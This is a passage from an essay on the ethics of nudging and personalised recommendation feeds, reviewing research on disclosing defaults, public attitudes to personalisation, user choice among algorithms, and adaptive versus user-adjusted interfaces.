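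The cafeteria may not be as transparent as Bovens supposes, because the arrangement of the food alone doesn't reveal the motive. A shop that puts sweets beside the till to raise its profits uses the same trick as a school that puts fruit first. Hansen later uses a stricter definition in *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics*, calling a nudge transparent only if the people it affects can infer who designed it, what the designer wants to achieve and how.

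De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that a nudge can be easy to resist without being transparent. For example, a student who hates fruit will walk past it without wondering why it was there. She gets the lunch she wants, but if she also minds the school trying to steer her, she has no way of finding out that it tried.

### Do nudges need secrecy?

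Bovens had a plausible reason to think openness would weaken a nudge. People buying a new car often add an expensive radio they would never pay for a day later. When someone points this out, they usually try to be more consistent. Students might likewise correct for the order of the food if they knew about it.

Nudges in general may not have much effect to lose. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) re-examines a 2022 meta-analysis that combined 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. But researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures. The blog post *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a larger synthesis of 14 meta-analyses in which the average became indistinguishable from zero after correction for this bias. However, an average over text messages, food labels and pension plans is a poor guide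 to the effect of any one of them. Most tests of whether secrecy matters have used defaults, and in the main experiments the default clearly worked.

*Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) studied advance directives, the documents in which people state what medical treatment they would want if they were dying and unable to speak for themselves. The participants were Carnegie Mellon University alumni and *New York Times* readers, with an average age of about 50. (The article gives their number as 758 in one place and 1,027 in another.) They filled in a hypothetical form about five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes. For a random half, the answers that would prolong life were already ticked, and for the rest, the answers that would keep them comfortable were. Some participants read about the defaults before they began, and others only afterwards. Everyone then filled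 in a second form with nothing ticked.

Among people who didn't yet know about the defaults, 46.9% of answers favoured comfort when comfort was the default and 30.2% when prolonging life was, a gap of about 17 percentage points. Among people warned in advance, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%, a gap of about 10 points. When people who learned of the default afterwards answered again on the blank form, the gap was still 11 points.

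The default's effect survived disclosure, as Loewenstein and colleagues stress, but it fell substantially, from 17 points to 10. They had told people that others were getting the opposite default, so nobody could take it as advice. With advance warning, the effect was statistically significant for only one of the five treatments and for the average of all five. The defaults also had no effect on people's overall goal, since more than three quarters wanted comfort whichever option the form had ticked. This may be because the participants were well educated and their choices hypothetical. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues gave real directives to 132 seriously ill patients, and the defaults had a large influence on overall goals.

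Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, went further by telling people how the default was meant to influence them. In one experiment, 363 students imagined joining a social network and made twenty choices about sharing their data. They shared an average of 6.4 items when sharing was the default and 4.8 when it was not. In another, 429 online workers chose how many extra surveys to complete for two cents each. They completed an average of 9.6 surveys in total when all eleven were the default and 7.0 when only one was. The disclosure did not reliably change the default's effect in either experiment.

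Steffel and colleagues also offered free hot chocolate to 210 people on a university campus. With a sign explaining the purpose of the default, 90% took whipped cream when it came automatically and 2% when they had to ask. Without the sign, the figures were 100% and 6%. When they combined their other experiments on disclosure, the average default effect was 1.29 standard deviations with disclosure and 1.16 without, which is not a meaningful difference.

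Their explanation is that people don't know how to correct for a default. Someone who sees a ticked box tends to think first of reasons to leave it ticked, and knowing that this happens doesn't bring to mind reasons to untick it. Consistent with this, when a fictional landlord disclosed that he wanted tenants to choose luxury fittings, they chose 4.9 on average instead of 6.1, but they were still much more likely to choose the fittings if these were the default.

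In *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) used larger stakes than is usual in this research, though the sums were still small. In laboratory experiments, a default suggested that participants contribute €8 of their €10 fee to reducing carbon emissions, and different groups read different explanations of the default. According to the 2016 version of the paper, the default raised contributions. Telling people its purpose, with or without its likely influence, didn't significantly change what they gave. The results were less conclusive when people read only about the influence.

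A few studies have found that disclosing a nudge weakens it. In one study reviewed in Michaelsen's *Transparency and nudging* (2024), the share of people giving part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50% when the nudge was disclosed. In another, disclosure weakened a nudge that encouraged people to choose a riskier lottery by telling them what others did. Most of the studies in the review found no change, and a few found that disclosure made people comply more.

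The latest meta-analysis, *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025), found that open nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). It combined 117 results from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. An earlier version, *'Fear of the Light'?*, had concluded only that openness did not reduce the effect. The new advantage looks fragile. It disappeared in the subset of studies that also had a group without any nudge, and two of the three corrections for publication bias removed it, while the third made it larger. The meta-analysis also leaves out Loewenstein and colleagues' experiment, where disclosure was associated with a smaller effect.

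Michaelsen gives good reasons why a disclosure might appear to help. In most experiments with real choices, the researcher sets the default and benefits if people keep it, for instance by getting more questions answered. Some disclosures amount to a plea for help with the research. Participants often come from online panels, where the researcher decides whether to approve their work, so they have a reason to please the researcher. In one study, the disclosure influenced people even without the default, apparently more than the default did.

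A more basic problem is that many participants never notice what the researchers disclose. Michaelsen looked at studies that had checked for this and found that often only about half of the participants or fewer could correctly identify what the message had told them. In one pair of experiments, about a third of people noticed an undisclosed default, and almost 60% noticed it when a message pointed it out. The studies therefore show the effect of telling people about a nudge, which is not quite the same as the effect of people understanding it.

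Even so, it is now hard to justify hiding a default by arguing that disclosure would stop it from working. If Nora's app turns autoplay on by default, the company can tell her so without losing much influence over her choice, but that also means the notice won't do much to protect her. In later experiments, Steffel and colleagues reduced the effect of a default by getting people to consider both options and say which they preferred. The app could leave the switch unset and ask Nora to choose.

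### Whether people think a disclosed nudge is fair

Disclosure could change what people think of the person who influenced them even if it didn't change their choices. Steffel and colleagues tested this with 779 people who imagined renting a flat. Participants rated the landlord's way of presenting the options as slightly fairer if he had explained its intended effect (5.6 against 5.3 on a seven-point scale). In another experiment, 817 people read the explanation either before or after choosing. Those who read it beforehand rated the landlord as more ethical (5.0 against 4.4) and were more willing to deal with him again (4.7 against 4.0).

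Explaining the default in advance raised people's willingness to deal with the landlord by more than a point when he wanted to help the environment, but by less than half a point when he wanted a tax break. A company that explains its defaults may therefore earn some goodwill without giving up any influence, though it will earn less if it has to admit that it wants more viewing time.

Other experiments are less encouraging. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues found that openness had no overall effect on what people thought of the nudge or its source. In Michaelsen's review, telling people about a nudge in advance usually didn't change their sense of autonomy or their satisfaction, but in some studies people thought worse of the designer when they learned about a default afterwards. One team found that disclosure made people feel more deceived, but the result did not replicate. Surveys show a preference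 for open influence, but they usually compare different kinds of intervention, such as a leaflet and a default, so people may prefer the leaflet for reasons other than its openness.

These findings make a fairness rating a poor measure of whether Nora still decides for herself. She might rate the app highly because it was honest about autoplay, then watch for exactly as long as she would have without the notice. In that case, the company has respected her preference if she wanted only honesty, but not if she wanted to avoid being steered.

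### When the nudge is personal and keeps changing

Everyone in a cafeteria sees the same counter. A personalised counter would rearrange itself for each student, based on what she took before and which displays worked on students like her, and would try something else whenever an arrangement failed. In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung named this kind of influence the "hypernudge". A designer can analyse large amounts of data to fit a choice to the individual, and keep revising it as she responds and as new patterns appear in the population. Nora's feed works much like this.

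Announcing the type of nudge tells people far less in such a case. Students who are told that their school puts the healthier food first can work out every instance. But if the company behind Nora's app tells her that it orders videos to suit her, she still can't work out why a particular gossip clip came up at one in the morning, or whether the app chose that moment because she finds it hard to stop when she is tired. Of the three things on Hansen's list, the notice identifies the designer and perhaps gives a vague idea of the intention, but it leaves out the means. The company's own engineers may not know the means either if the software found the pattern in viewing records.

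Bovens's watchful person also has a harder job with a personalized feed. In the cafeteria, one observant student can complain on behalf of everyone, because they all face the same arrangement. Nora sees only her own feed, and it may have changed by the time she describes it to somebody else. She can't compare it with the feed she would have had if the company had known less about her. Somebody would have to compare many people's feeds over time to notice what Bovens wanted citizens to catch.

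Labelling every instance is hardly practical, since an hour of twenty-second clips contains 180 of them. The experiments on defaults also don't show how people would react to such labels. In those experiments, researchers disclosed a single fixed default whose direction they could state in a sentence, and most participants chose only once. A hypernudge can also adapt to the disclosure. If Nora skips clips with a certain label, her skipping becomes more data about what works on her.

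The test of whether people are better off by their own judgement also gets weaker. Mary would have liked either of her two possible plans. A feed can try thousands of sequences and keep those after which people say they are satisfied, so their approval may show only that the feed found sequences that produce it.

Personal, constantly revised influence isn't wrong in itself. Sunstein's navigation device is both, and drivers are grateful when it sends them round a traffic jam. But the driver types in the destination and can see at once if the device is taking her somewhere else. Nora never told her feed what she wanted from it, so she has no stated goal to check its choices against.

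### Nudging oneself

People can also nudge themselves. In *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect* (2022), the philosopher Samuli Reijula and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig call this "self-nudging" and propose teaching people how nudges work so that they can arrange their own surroundings, for example by setting reminders or keeping temptations out of easy reach. Nora could move the video app off the first screen of her phone, turn off autoplay and leave the phone in the kitchen at night. Nobody else has to guess what she wants, and she knows about the influence because she set it up.

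Bovens likewise has little objection to people nudging themselves. For example, someone on a diet may move the carrots to the front of the fridge. Her decision to do this is autonomous, but Bovens thinks she does not act autonomously when she later grabs a carrot just because it is in front, since being in front is no reason to eat something. He also suspects that such tricks work best when she has half forgotten them, so a self-nudge may have to become slightly hidden from the person who designed it.

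That seems worth accepting if the plan expresses what she values. If it only enforces leftover guilt, it will support the wrong motive, but she can at least undo it when she changes her mind. Undoing it is easier if she has left her phone in the kitchen than if she has set a lock for a month.

Self-nudging also helps only people who think they have a problem. Jane, who is content with her cake, will leave the fridge as it is, and a viewer whose feed has persuaded him that his habits are fine will leave the feed as it is. People who see a problem need time and some knowledge of what works on them, and a company that studies millions of people's behaviour will usually know more about that than they do.

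The most serious limit is that people don't control their feeds the way they control their own kitchens. Nora can't reorder the videos, and she can turn off autoplay only if the company provides a switch. The company may also lose money when the tools work. Sugden's figures on the panic button come from a newspaper report about the betting firm's complaint that the button was hurting its profits.

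## What kinds of influence people say they accept, and what they choose

To respect Nora's preferences about influence, the company behind her app would first have to find out what they are. It could ask her, but her answer would depend on the question. It could also give her settings and watch how she uses them, but people leave settings alone for many reasons. Researchers have tried both methods. Many people object in surveys to the ways companies tailor content to them, but when a company offers a control, often only a minority use it. A designer could take this as proof that the objections aren't serious.

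### Liking the service but not the data collection

In autumn 2019, just over 1,000 people in each of Germany, Great Britain and the United States answered an online survey about personalization. The samples matched each country's population aged 18 to 65 by age, gender and education. Respondents rated each practice on a four-point scale from "not acceptable at all" to "very acceptable". The table combines the two favourable answers or the two unfavourable ones:

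| | Germany | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept personalized film and music recommendations | 77% | 84% | 88% |
| Accept sites recording which videos they watch | 44% | 52% | 62% |
| Reject sites recording their location history | 69% | 57% | 55% |
| Reject personalized political advertising | 61% | 61% | 51% |

Most Germans and Britons also rejected personalized news feeds on social media (57% and 51%), while 62% of Americans accepted them. Political views made little difference to these attitudes.

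Most people want something like Nora's recommendations, but many of them don't want the app to keep the records those recommendations are based on. Depending on the country, between 64% and 75% of respondents rated personalized services as more acceptable, on average, than both the use of facts about them and the recording of their behaviour.

Part of the explanation may be that people don't realize the services need the data. Fewer than half of the respondents in each country knew that social media companies use AI to curate news feeds. But ignorance can't explain everything, because the question about services mentioned that websites would "collect and use data about you".

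The wording may also have exaggerated the difference. The question about using facts such as respondents' age or income covered only advertising, which people may like less than film recommendations. The list of recorded behaviour included the content of emails, which probably lowered the average. A survey that asked only about video recommendations and viewing records would more fairly test what people think about an app like Nora's.

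### Editors, friends and past behaviour

Other surveys ask people to compare methods of selection. Thurman, Moeller and colleagues (2019), in *My friends, editors, algorithms, and I*, analysed answers that 53,314 online news readers in 26 countries gave in early 2016. Respondents said how far they agreed that each of three methods was a good way to get news: automatic selection based on what they had read before, selection by editors and journalists, and automatic selection based on what their friends had read.

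People rated selection based on their own past behaviour slightly above selection by editors, and editors slightly above friends. Their own past behaviour came first in 19 countries. Editors came first in six, including Germany, France and Brazil, and friends came first only in South Korea.

People can call something a good way to get news without accepting it. Nora might agree that her feed is good at finding gossip and still mind how it learned to find it. The answers also may not express views about particular methods. People who worried about privacy were less keen on all three methods, including selection by editors, who need no data about their readers. Thurman and colleagues suggest that some people may be less willing to let anyone, human or machine, choose their news.

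People's answers also depend on how the method is described. Thurman and colleagues call selection by past behaviour "user tracking" in their article, but the questionnaire didn't use that phrase. They cite a 2009 survey of 1,000 Americans by Joseph Turow and others, in which 45% said they would or might want websites to show them news tailored to their interests. Only 17% to 29% still did if the tailoring involved tracking their browsing. If the 26-country survey had mentioned tracking, respondents might well have preferred selection by editors.

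People were less favourable towards feeds in a more recent survey, the Reuters Institute's *How audiences think about news personalisation in the AI era* (2025), which measured how comfortable people in 27 markets felt with automated selection. They were most comfortable with it for weather, and majorities accepted it for music and online television. Just under half were comfortable with it for news, and comfort was lowest for social media and video feeds. On social media, 54% of people under 35 were comfortable with it, compared with 38% of older people.

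Yet people keep using these feeds. Social media and video networks have overtaken television news and news organizations' own websites and apps as the most widely used way of getting news, according to the Reuters Institute's *Digital news report 2026*, which draws on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Someone may use a feed because her friends are on it or because the videos are good, so her use of it doesn't show that she accepts its methods.

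Discomfort is just as hard to interpret, because a comfort rating groups together people who object for different reasons. The Reuters Institute collected comments from respondents who disliked personalized news. One American woman complained that "the algorithm is always wrong about me". Others feared that an algorithm based on their interests would make them miss important stories. A man in Argentina objected to having news "imposed on or chosen for me". A more accurate algorithm would satisfy the American woman, and a fixed place for the day's main stories might satisfy those who fear missing something. Neither would satisfy the Argentine man, whose preference is about the influence itself.

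The same survey asked about newer uses of AI to adapt news to the individual, and each interested fewer than 30% of people. The two most popular were article summaries (27%) and translation (24%), according to Press Gazette. These figures don't measure opposition, since people can be uninterested in a use without objecting to it. Interest in summaries is also weak evidence that people would accept an AI assistant that quietly adapts to them, because someone who asks for a shorter article knows what she is getting.

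### Separating the method from the goal

A related problem with surveys about nudges is that people may approve of a nudge only because they like its purpose. In September 2015, about 7,000 people in Denmark, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom said whether they approved of fifteen hypothetical policies. People across the six countries broadly supported twelve of them, including calorie labels and automatic enrolment in green energy, and broadly opposed the other three. Two of those three were defaults that would take money from people unless they objected, one for carbon offsets and one for the Red Cross.

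The third was subliminal advertising in cinemas against smoking and overeating, which closely resembles Bovens's example of the hidden carrot-eaters. An average of 42.5% still approved of it. Some of them may have been thinking more about smoking than about the method.

People don't always approve of influence, even when the method is open. Sunstein (2015), in *Which Nudges Do People Like?*, found that majorities in the United States opposed twelve hypothetical nudges, five of which were education campaigns or disclosure requirements. Majorities supported twenty-two others, which were closer to what governments actually do. In surveys in five countries in 2017 and 2018, people who trusted public institutions more were more likely to approve of nudges.

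Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, better isolated the method of influence. They ran online experiments with students at six universities in Germany, Israel and the United States. In one, students imagined working for a firm that offered a savings account with an attractive interest rate, but they couldn't withdraw the money for ten years. Some could choose to join a plan that paid 8% of their salary into the account every month until they cancelled it. Others read that the government had made employers enrol everyone in the same plan, and that they could leave it.

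When students decided for themselves whether to join, 74% of the Germans, 79% of the Israelis and 78% of the Americans did. When the government enrolled them, 42% to 55% of the Germans stayed in, depending on the order of the questions, as did 68% to 70% of the Israelis and 60% to 65% of the Americans. Defaults usually raise participation, but here participation was lower. Arad and Rubinstein suggest that some students were resisting pressure.

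Among the students who would have joined the plan on their own, 59% of the Germans, 26% of the Israelis and 42% of the Americans disliked the government enrolling people automatically. Since these students wanted the plan, this is good evidence that people can object to a method of influence without disliking its outcome. But no money was at stake, and the earlier experiments on disclosure suggest that many of these students might have stayed in a real plan whatever they thought of the method.

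Arad and Rubinstein also asked students to compare two measures with the same goal, varying how well each worked. One required restaurants to list their dishes from most to least healthy, and the other was a phone app with nutritional information. About half of the Germans, slightly more of the Israelis and two thirds of the Americans always chose whichever worked better. But 37% of the Germans, 35% of the Israelis and 21% of the Americans preferred the app even when it was less effective, and almost half of those students would have given up at least 12% in effectiveness to have it. These figures exclude students who thought the government shouldn't intervene in people's eating at all.

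In another experiment, students compared green labels on healthy food with background music that would unconsciously discourage people in workplace cafeterias from eating badly. Between 55% and 67% would have accepted less effective labels to avoid the music. About half of those who didn't oppose the music still worried about manipulation. In Israel and the United States, students objected less if an employer played the music than if the government required it.

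A company could use this technique with Nora. It could describe a feed that secretly experiments on her and finds slightly more videos she enjoys, and another that asks first and finds slightly fewer. By varying the difference, it could learn how much enjoyment she would give up to avoid the secret experiments. That would show how much the preference matters to her, which a rating from "very positive" to "very negative" does not. She would have to trust the company's figures, and the company would have to decide how to measure enjoyment.

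### What people do with a choice of algorithm

Questionnaires about imaginary situations are limited evidence of what people choose. In *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*, Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues studied real choices on MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site. In November 2014 the site launched a new version and randomly assigned each existing user one of three algorithms.

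The simplest algorithm, which the site called the Peasant, relied on average ratings and was described to users as non-personalized. The Warrior recommended films whose ratings resembled those of films the user had liked. The Wizard used matrix factorization, which finds hidden patterns in everyone's ratings, to predict the user's own. The site also offered a fourth algorithm, the Bard, which used groups of films that the user had picked. A short notice told users that they could switch algorithms, and a menu at the top of the page let them do so immediately.

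Over about five months, 748 of the 3,005 users (24.9%) switched at least once. Half of them made three changes or fewer, although one person made 7,296. Most experimented early, usually in one or two visits, and then left the setting alone. Of those who switched, 72% settled on a different algorithm from the one they started with. The Wizard was the most popular, followed fairly closely by the Warrior, and far fewer people chose the Peasant.

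So most people who made a choice wanted personalization. But the site had told them which algorithm was non-personalized, and as Ekstrand and colleagues point out, users may have liked the idea of personalization more than the films it produced. They had also given the site their ratings deliberately, so their choice doesn't show that they would accept an app that times how long they linger on each clip.

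These users were also unusually committed. Half had held their accounts for more than four years, and they had typically rated hundreds of films. They also received a notice and had an easy control that took effect immediately. If an ordinary video app hid a switch in its settings, probably fewer than a quarter of its users would try it.

A company also needs to know whether people choose well. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested this with 284 Americans who repeatedly chose from lists of ten lotteries with prizes of $0, $5 and $10. Schleef first measured each person's attitude to risk. One algorithm then ranked the lotteries by how much that person should value them. The other also served the interests of an imaginary platform that had to pay out the prizes. It ranked each lottery by

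score = (C / 10)^(1 − ω) − E / 10

where C is the certain sum that the participant would find exactly as good as the lottery, ω is her aversion to risk, and E is the lottery's average payout, which is what it costs the platform. If she liked two lotteries equally, this algorithm put the cheaper one higher. A shopping site might do something similar by promoting products that customers like and that earn it a large profit.

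Participants used two algorithms, which they knew only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2", for ten rounds each. They picked the top lottery 44.6% of the time with the algorithm that served their interests and 21.3% of the time with the platform's. The platform's algorithm cost them about $0.70 a round in average winnings, or $0.57 after allowing for their attitudes to risk.

Schleef then gave each person a dollar and a slider that set the odds of getting either algorithm for ten more rounds. Even odds were free, and guaranteeing one algorithm cost the whole dollar. People paid an average of 14 cents towards the better algorithm, and those who had gained more from it didn't pay noticeably more. Schleef concludes that people don't reliably recognize or value a recommender that serves their interests, so letting them choose between algorithms may not be enough to protect them.

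The slider is weak evidence for this. Schleef calculated that the better algorithm never raised winnings enough to cover its price, so a participant who understood it perfectly and cared only about money would have left the slider in the middle. Letting participants choose at no charge would have tested more clearly whether they could tell the algorithms apart. Schleef also left the final ten rounds out of the analysis of outcomes. The experiment therefore shows that a better algorithm makes people better off, but not that letting them choose one does.

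Neither experiment let people choose between open and hidden influence. Schleef's participants could judge the algorithms only by their results, and Nora might choose differently if the company told her how each algorithm would try to influence her.

### Why people leave the controls alone

Three quarters of the MovieLens users never switched algorithms. The site had assigned the algorithms at random, so these users can't all have started with their favourite, and some would presumably have switched if they had tried the alternatives. A company could therefore be wrong to conclude that users who don't switch are happy with what they have.

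Uptake also varies widely with what companies and researchers offer. Very few gamblers pressed the betting firm's panic button in a given week, while most participants in Allcott and his co-authors' experiment set themselves binding screen-time limits. In the 2019 survey, about 60% of respondents in each country said they had used Facebook's privacy settings in the past year, and around half said the same of Google's. People may exaggerate their use, but those who worried more about privacy were more likely to use the settings, which suggests their worries were sincere.

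Some people don't use a control because they don't know about it. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026), a study of people who build custom feeds for the social network Bluesky, notes that many users of the big platforms don't know what options they have for personalizing their feeds. Users who don't realize that software chooses their posts have no reason to look for such options.

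The effort involved puts other people off. According to the Bluesky study, adjusting a feed also doesn't fit well with using it for entertainment, and people may struggle to say what they want. Nora opens the app at the end of the day partly to avoid making decisions. She could feel strongly about secret experiments and still not spend ten minutes searching the settings for a way to refuse them.

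People may also doubt that the control works, and sometimes they are right. This doubt is hard to detect from usage records. MovieLens users typically made a few changes and then stopped. Because they kept coming back to the site, Ekstrand and colleagues think they were fairly satisfied. But someone who pressed "not interested" three times, saw no difference and stopped using the button would leave a similar record.

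Many users steer their feeds without using the official controls. Participants in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) deliberately lingered on posts, followed accounts or refreshed the page to influence what came next. Some talked aloud about a topic because they believed the platform was listening. Others switched to less personalized platforms or uninstalled apps when their feeds became monotonous. *PILOT* describes people who avoid posts they would enjoy because they fear the effect on later recommendations. A company that counted only clicks on its settings page would wrongly record all these people as unconcerned.

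Participants also paid less attention to the separate page for accounts they followed, because the main feed already included those accounts' posts. Low use of an alternative feed can therefore mean that people already get what it offers elsewhere.

A company could separate most of these explanations with an experiment. Suppose Nora's app has a setting that stops it from testing experimental clips on her. The company could randomly divide its users into four groups:

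- The first group hears nothing about the setting.
- The second gets a message that explains the setting and where to find it.
- The third gets the same message with two equally prominent buttons, one to allow the tests and one to refuse them, and neither selected in advance.
- The fourth gets the message, the buttons and a convincing demonstration that refusing really does stop the tests.

If many more people refuse in the second group than in the first, ignorance was keeping them from refusing. A further rise in the third group would suggest that effort was also a barrier, and another in the fourth would suggest that distrust was. Randomly switching the setting on for some people and off for others would be less informative, because someone too tired to change it and someone indifferent to it would both leave it unchanged.

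The messages could create concern as well as reveal it. The company could check by varying the wording and asking the same people again a month later. If their answers changed with every rewording, the company would have little reason to treat any one answer as a settled preference.

Some people would allow the tests even if they understood them, could refuse with one tap and believed refusing would work. They might be indifferent, or they might like the surprises the tests bring. Arad and Rubinstein's method could distinguish the two, because an indifferent person wouldn't give up any enjoyment to keep the tests or to avoid them.

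## Silent adaptation compared with manual adjustment

Suppose Nora would like less gossip in her feed on weeknights. The app could notice that she stops reading sooner on those evenings and reduce the gossip without telling her, or it could give her a slider to adjust it herself. Shneiderman and Maes debated this choice at two conferences on interface design (*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, 1997).

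Ben Shneiderman wanted people to see their options and act on them directly. He demonstrated a program that showed about 1,500 films as dots and updated within a tenth of a second as the user moved sliders for length or popularity. He thought that if actions were quick, predictable and reversible, people would feel in control and take responsibility for what they did.

Pattie Maes defended software "agents", programs that learn a person's interests and act on them without waiting for instructions. One agent from her laboratory tracked someone's web browsing, inferred that he liked scuba diving, and looked ahead for pages about it. Maes argued that the web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, and that people have too little time to manage everything themselves. She said she would still leave engine repairs to a mechanic even if her car had a perfect interface for them.

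Maes conceded that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it, and said she had concentrated on tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting a dull web page. Shneiderman also conceded "half a point" by accepting that software may adapt out of sight if the part the user interacts with stays predictable. A car engine, for example, adjusts itself to the temperature, but the pedal still does what the driver expects.

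That compromise doesn't suit a feed very well. The engine's hidden adjustments help carry out a request the driver has just made with her foot. A feed's hidden adjustments decide what appears on the screen, so the part Nora uses can't stay predictable while they change. The argument that mistakes do little harm is also weaker for a feed, because several years of suggestions may change what she likes, even if one bad clip wastes only a few seconds.

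### What each approach does best

Silent adaptation takes no effort from Nora, so her feed can improve even if she never looks at the settings. It can keep up as her interests change. It can also respond to tastes she couldn't describe and no designer would think to provide a slider for, such as a liking for slow editing or a certain kind of voice.

With manual adjustment, Nora knows what she changed and when, so if the feed becomes dull, she can guess why and move the slider back. The change also easily passes Christman's test, since she chose it and was paying attention when it happened. And a slider can work without a record of everything she watches, which many people in the 2019 survey didn't want companies to keep.

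But a company that gives Nora forty sliders can use her responsibility for the settings as an excuse and tell her that any problem with her feed is her own fault.

König (2022), in *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm-based services*, argues that manual control has another drawback. To configure a recommender, a person has to translate her goals and values into terms the software can use, such as how much weight to give to recent or popular items. She learns to see herself as a set of measurable quantities, and König worries that this extends companies' existing monitoring of people. If Nora turns the gossip down but keeps watching it, the company learns that she wishes she watched less, which her viewing record didn't show.

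### An experiment with menus

In 2004, Findlater and McGrenere, in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, tested how efficiently people worked with each approach. Their 27 students picked items from drop-down menus that had a section at the top for up to four frequently used items. The experiment compared three versions:

- In the static menu, the four items never changed. The researchers had chosen the ones that the task would require most often.
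- In the adaptive menu, the software kept changing the four items according to what the student had used often or recently.
- In the adaptable menu, the section was empty at first, and students could fill it themselves during a break.

With each version, the students made the same 200 selections twice. The sequence came from an office assistant's real use of Microsoft Word, with the commands relabelled as cities, drinks and so on, so that knowing Word wouldn't help. The times below are for the second attempt:

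| | Static | Adaptive | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 307 seconds | 332 seconds | 319 seconds |
| Students who liked it best | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Students who thought it most efficient | 6 | 5 | 16 |
| Students who found it most frustrating | 10 | 15 | 1 |

The adaptive menu was reliably slower than the static one. It was also slower than the adaptable menu, but only among students who had already tried another version. Five students either didn't customize their menus or apparently misunderstood how to, and four of them had started with the adaptable version. The other 22 took 301 seconds with the menus they had arranged, about the same as with the static menus (302 seconds), which the researchers had designed knowing the task in advance. People can evidently adjust software well once they have seen a good arrangement.

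The thesis *Comparing static, adaptable, and adaptive menus* (2004) followed this up and found a hint that using an adaptive interface makes people more willing to customize. The effect wasn't statistically significant, but the study had little power to detect one. If the effect is real, a period of automatic adaptation could show people what a slider is for.

Significantly more students preferred the adaptable menu than the static one, but its lead over the adaptive menu, 15 to 8, could easily be due to chance. Most of the students also thought the adaptable menu was the most efficient, although it wasn't. Having control seems to have made the work feel faster.

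Students also spent an average of 142 seconds customizing, which saved them about 13 seconds per 200 selections compared with the adaptive menu. The office assistant took roughly four weeks to make that many selections, so she would have needed most of a year to recover the time. Someone who cared only about efficiency could reasonably let the software adapt the menu.

Menus are easy to evaluate, however, because a good menu gets people to the right item quickly, and that can be timed, unlike how well a feed suits Nora. The students had also read a description of the adaptive menu and could see it change, so the experiment didn't test secret adaptation. Even so, six students complained that the menu's inconsistency was frustrating.

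### Expertise, privacy and the promise of control

Two studies by S. Shyam Sundar and Sampada Marathe suggest that the better approach depends on the person. The studies compared a news site that readers tailored themselves with one that chose stories based on what they had viewed on a previous visit, according to Penn State's announcement, *Privacy top concern as users customize, personalize online experiences* (2010).

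"Power users", who were comfortable with technology and interested in controlling it, enjoyed the site more when they tailored it themselves. Other people enjoyed it more when the site tailored itself for them, and they tended to rate the tailored stories as better journalism. The power users weren't particularly impressed by those stories. Sundar's explanation was that they cared about how the site had chosen the stories as well as whether the stories were relevant, which makes theirs a preference about how they are influenced.

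In the second study, the site told readers either that it "may use" their browsing information to provide services or that it "will not use" it. The promise not to use the information reversed both groups' preferences. Power users became more willing to let the site tailor the news, because they trusted it and liked the convenience, while other readers now preferred to tailor it themselves. When the site said it might use the information, power users wanted more control, and other readers were more careful about what they read and explored less.

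A designer who had run only the first study might have given experts the sliders and everyone else automatic selection. Sundar and Marathe found that one sentence about data could make the opposite arrangement better. It's also unclear how readers thought the site would select content for them if it ignored their browsing. Some may have accepted the tailoring because they didn't realize what it required.

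Just being told that they have control can reassure people. Zhang, Wang and Jin, in *Privacy Concerns in Online Recommender Systems*, asked 385 Amazon customers to imagine that they had bought 26 products, from flowers to HIV tests. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how concerned they would be if Amazon used information about each product to make recommendations. Some read that they could control how much Amazon accessed their purchase history and personal details. For ordinary products, this lowered average concern about purchase history from 2.4 to 1.9, but concern about the ratings people had given products stayed at 2.1.

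Zhang and colleagues infer that control relieves concern about data a company gathers automatically but not about data people deliberately provide. A simpler explanation is that participants were promised control over their purchase history and personal details but not over their ratings. The difference between the two kinds of data also didn't appear for sensitive products, where control lowered concern overall from 4.0 to 3.5.

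These people worried less after only reading a sentence about control, without controlling anything themselves, though they didn't trust Amazon any more than the others did. König cites research in which even placebo controls could make users more satisfied. A fall in concern is therefore weak evidence that a control works, and the controls on real feeds need separate tests.

Manual control can also make people more concerned about privacy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that asking people for information makes them think about privacy, while collecting it silently doesn't. *Proactive vs. reactive personalization* raises the more practical objection that systems that let people state their preferences first have to keep asking them to act, which can spoil the experience. Nora could well first learn from a settings page that the app times how long she watches. She would then be more worried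 than before, but about something the app actually does.

### Designs that combine the two

The computer scientist Eric Horvitz responded to the debate over agents by looking for ways to combine automation with direct control. Designers have since developed many ways to do this, which differ mainly in when the user can give input.

An app can propose a change, such as showing less gossip, and wait for the user's answer. In *Exploring the Role of Interaction Data to Empower End-User Decision-Making*, Alves, Duarte and colleagues (2026) showed twelve people mock-ups of a program that records clicks and helps users rearrange their screens. Most could find improvements by studying a map of the clicks, but most preferred a finished suggestion that they could accept or alter. They also wanted to see the data so they could judge the suggestion.

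This arrangement saves work and leaves the decision with the user. It may also help people who customize badly. In *What role can adaptive support play in an adaptable system?*, Bunt, Conati and McGrenere (2004) used simulations to show that some ways of customizing are much less efficient than others, and they suggested adding automatic advice. However, whoever writes the proposals decides which changes the user considers. Nora's app might often offer to show her less gossip but never offer to show her fewer advertisements.

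An app can also make the change and then announce it, for example by telling Nora that it is showing less gossip because she has been skipping it. She doesn't have to do anything, but she can object. But as the experiments on nudges showed, many people don't take in such notices, so announcements would work best for occasional, important changes.

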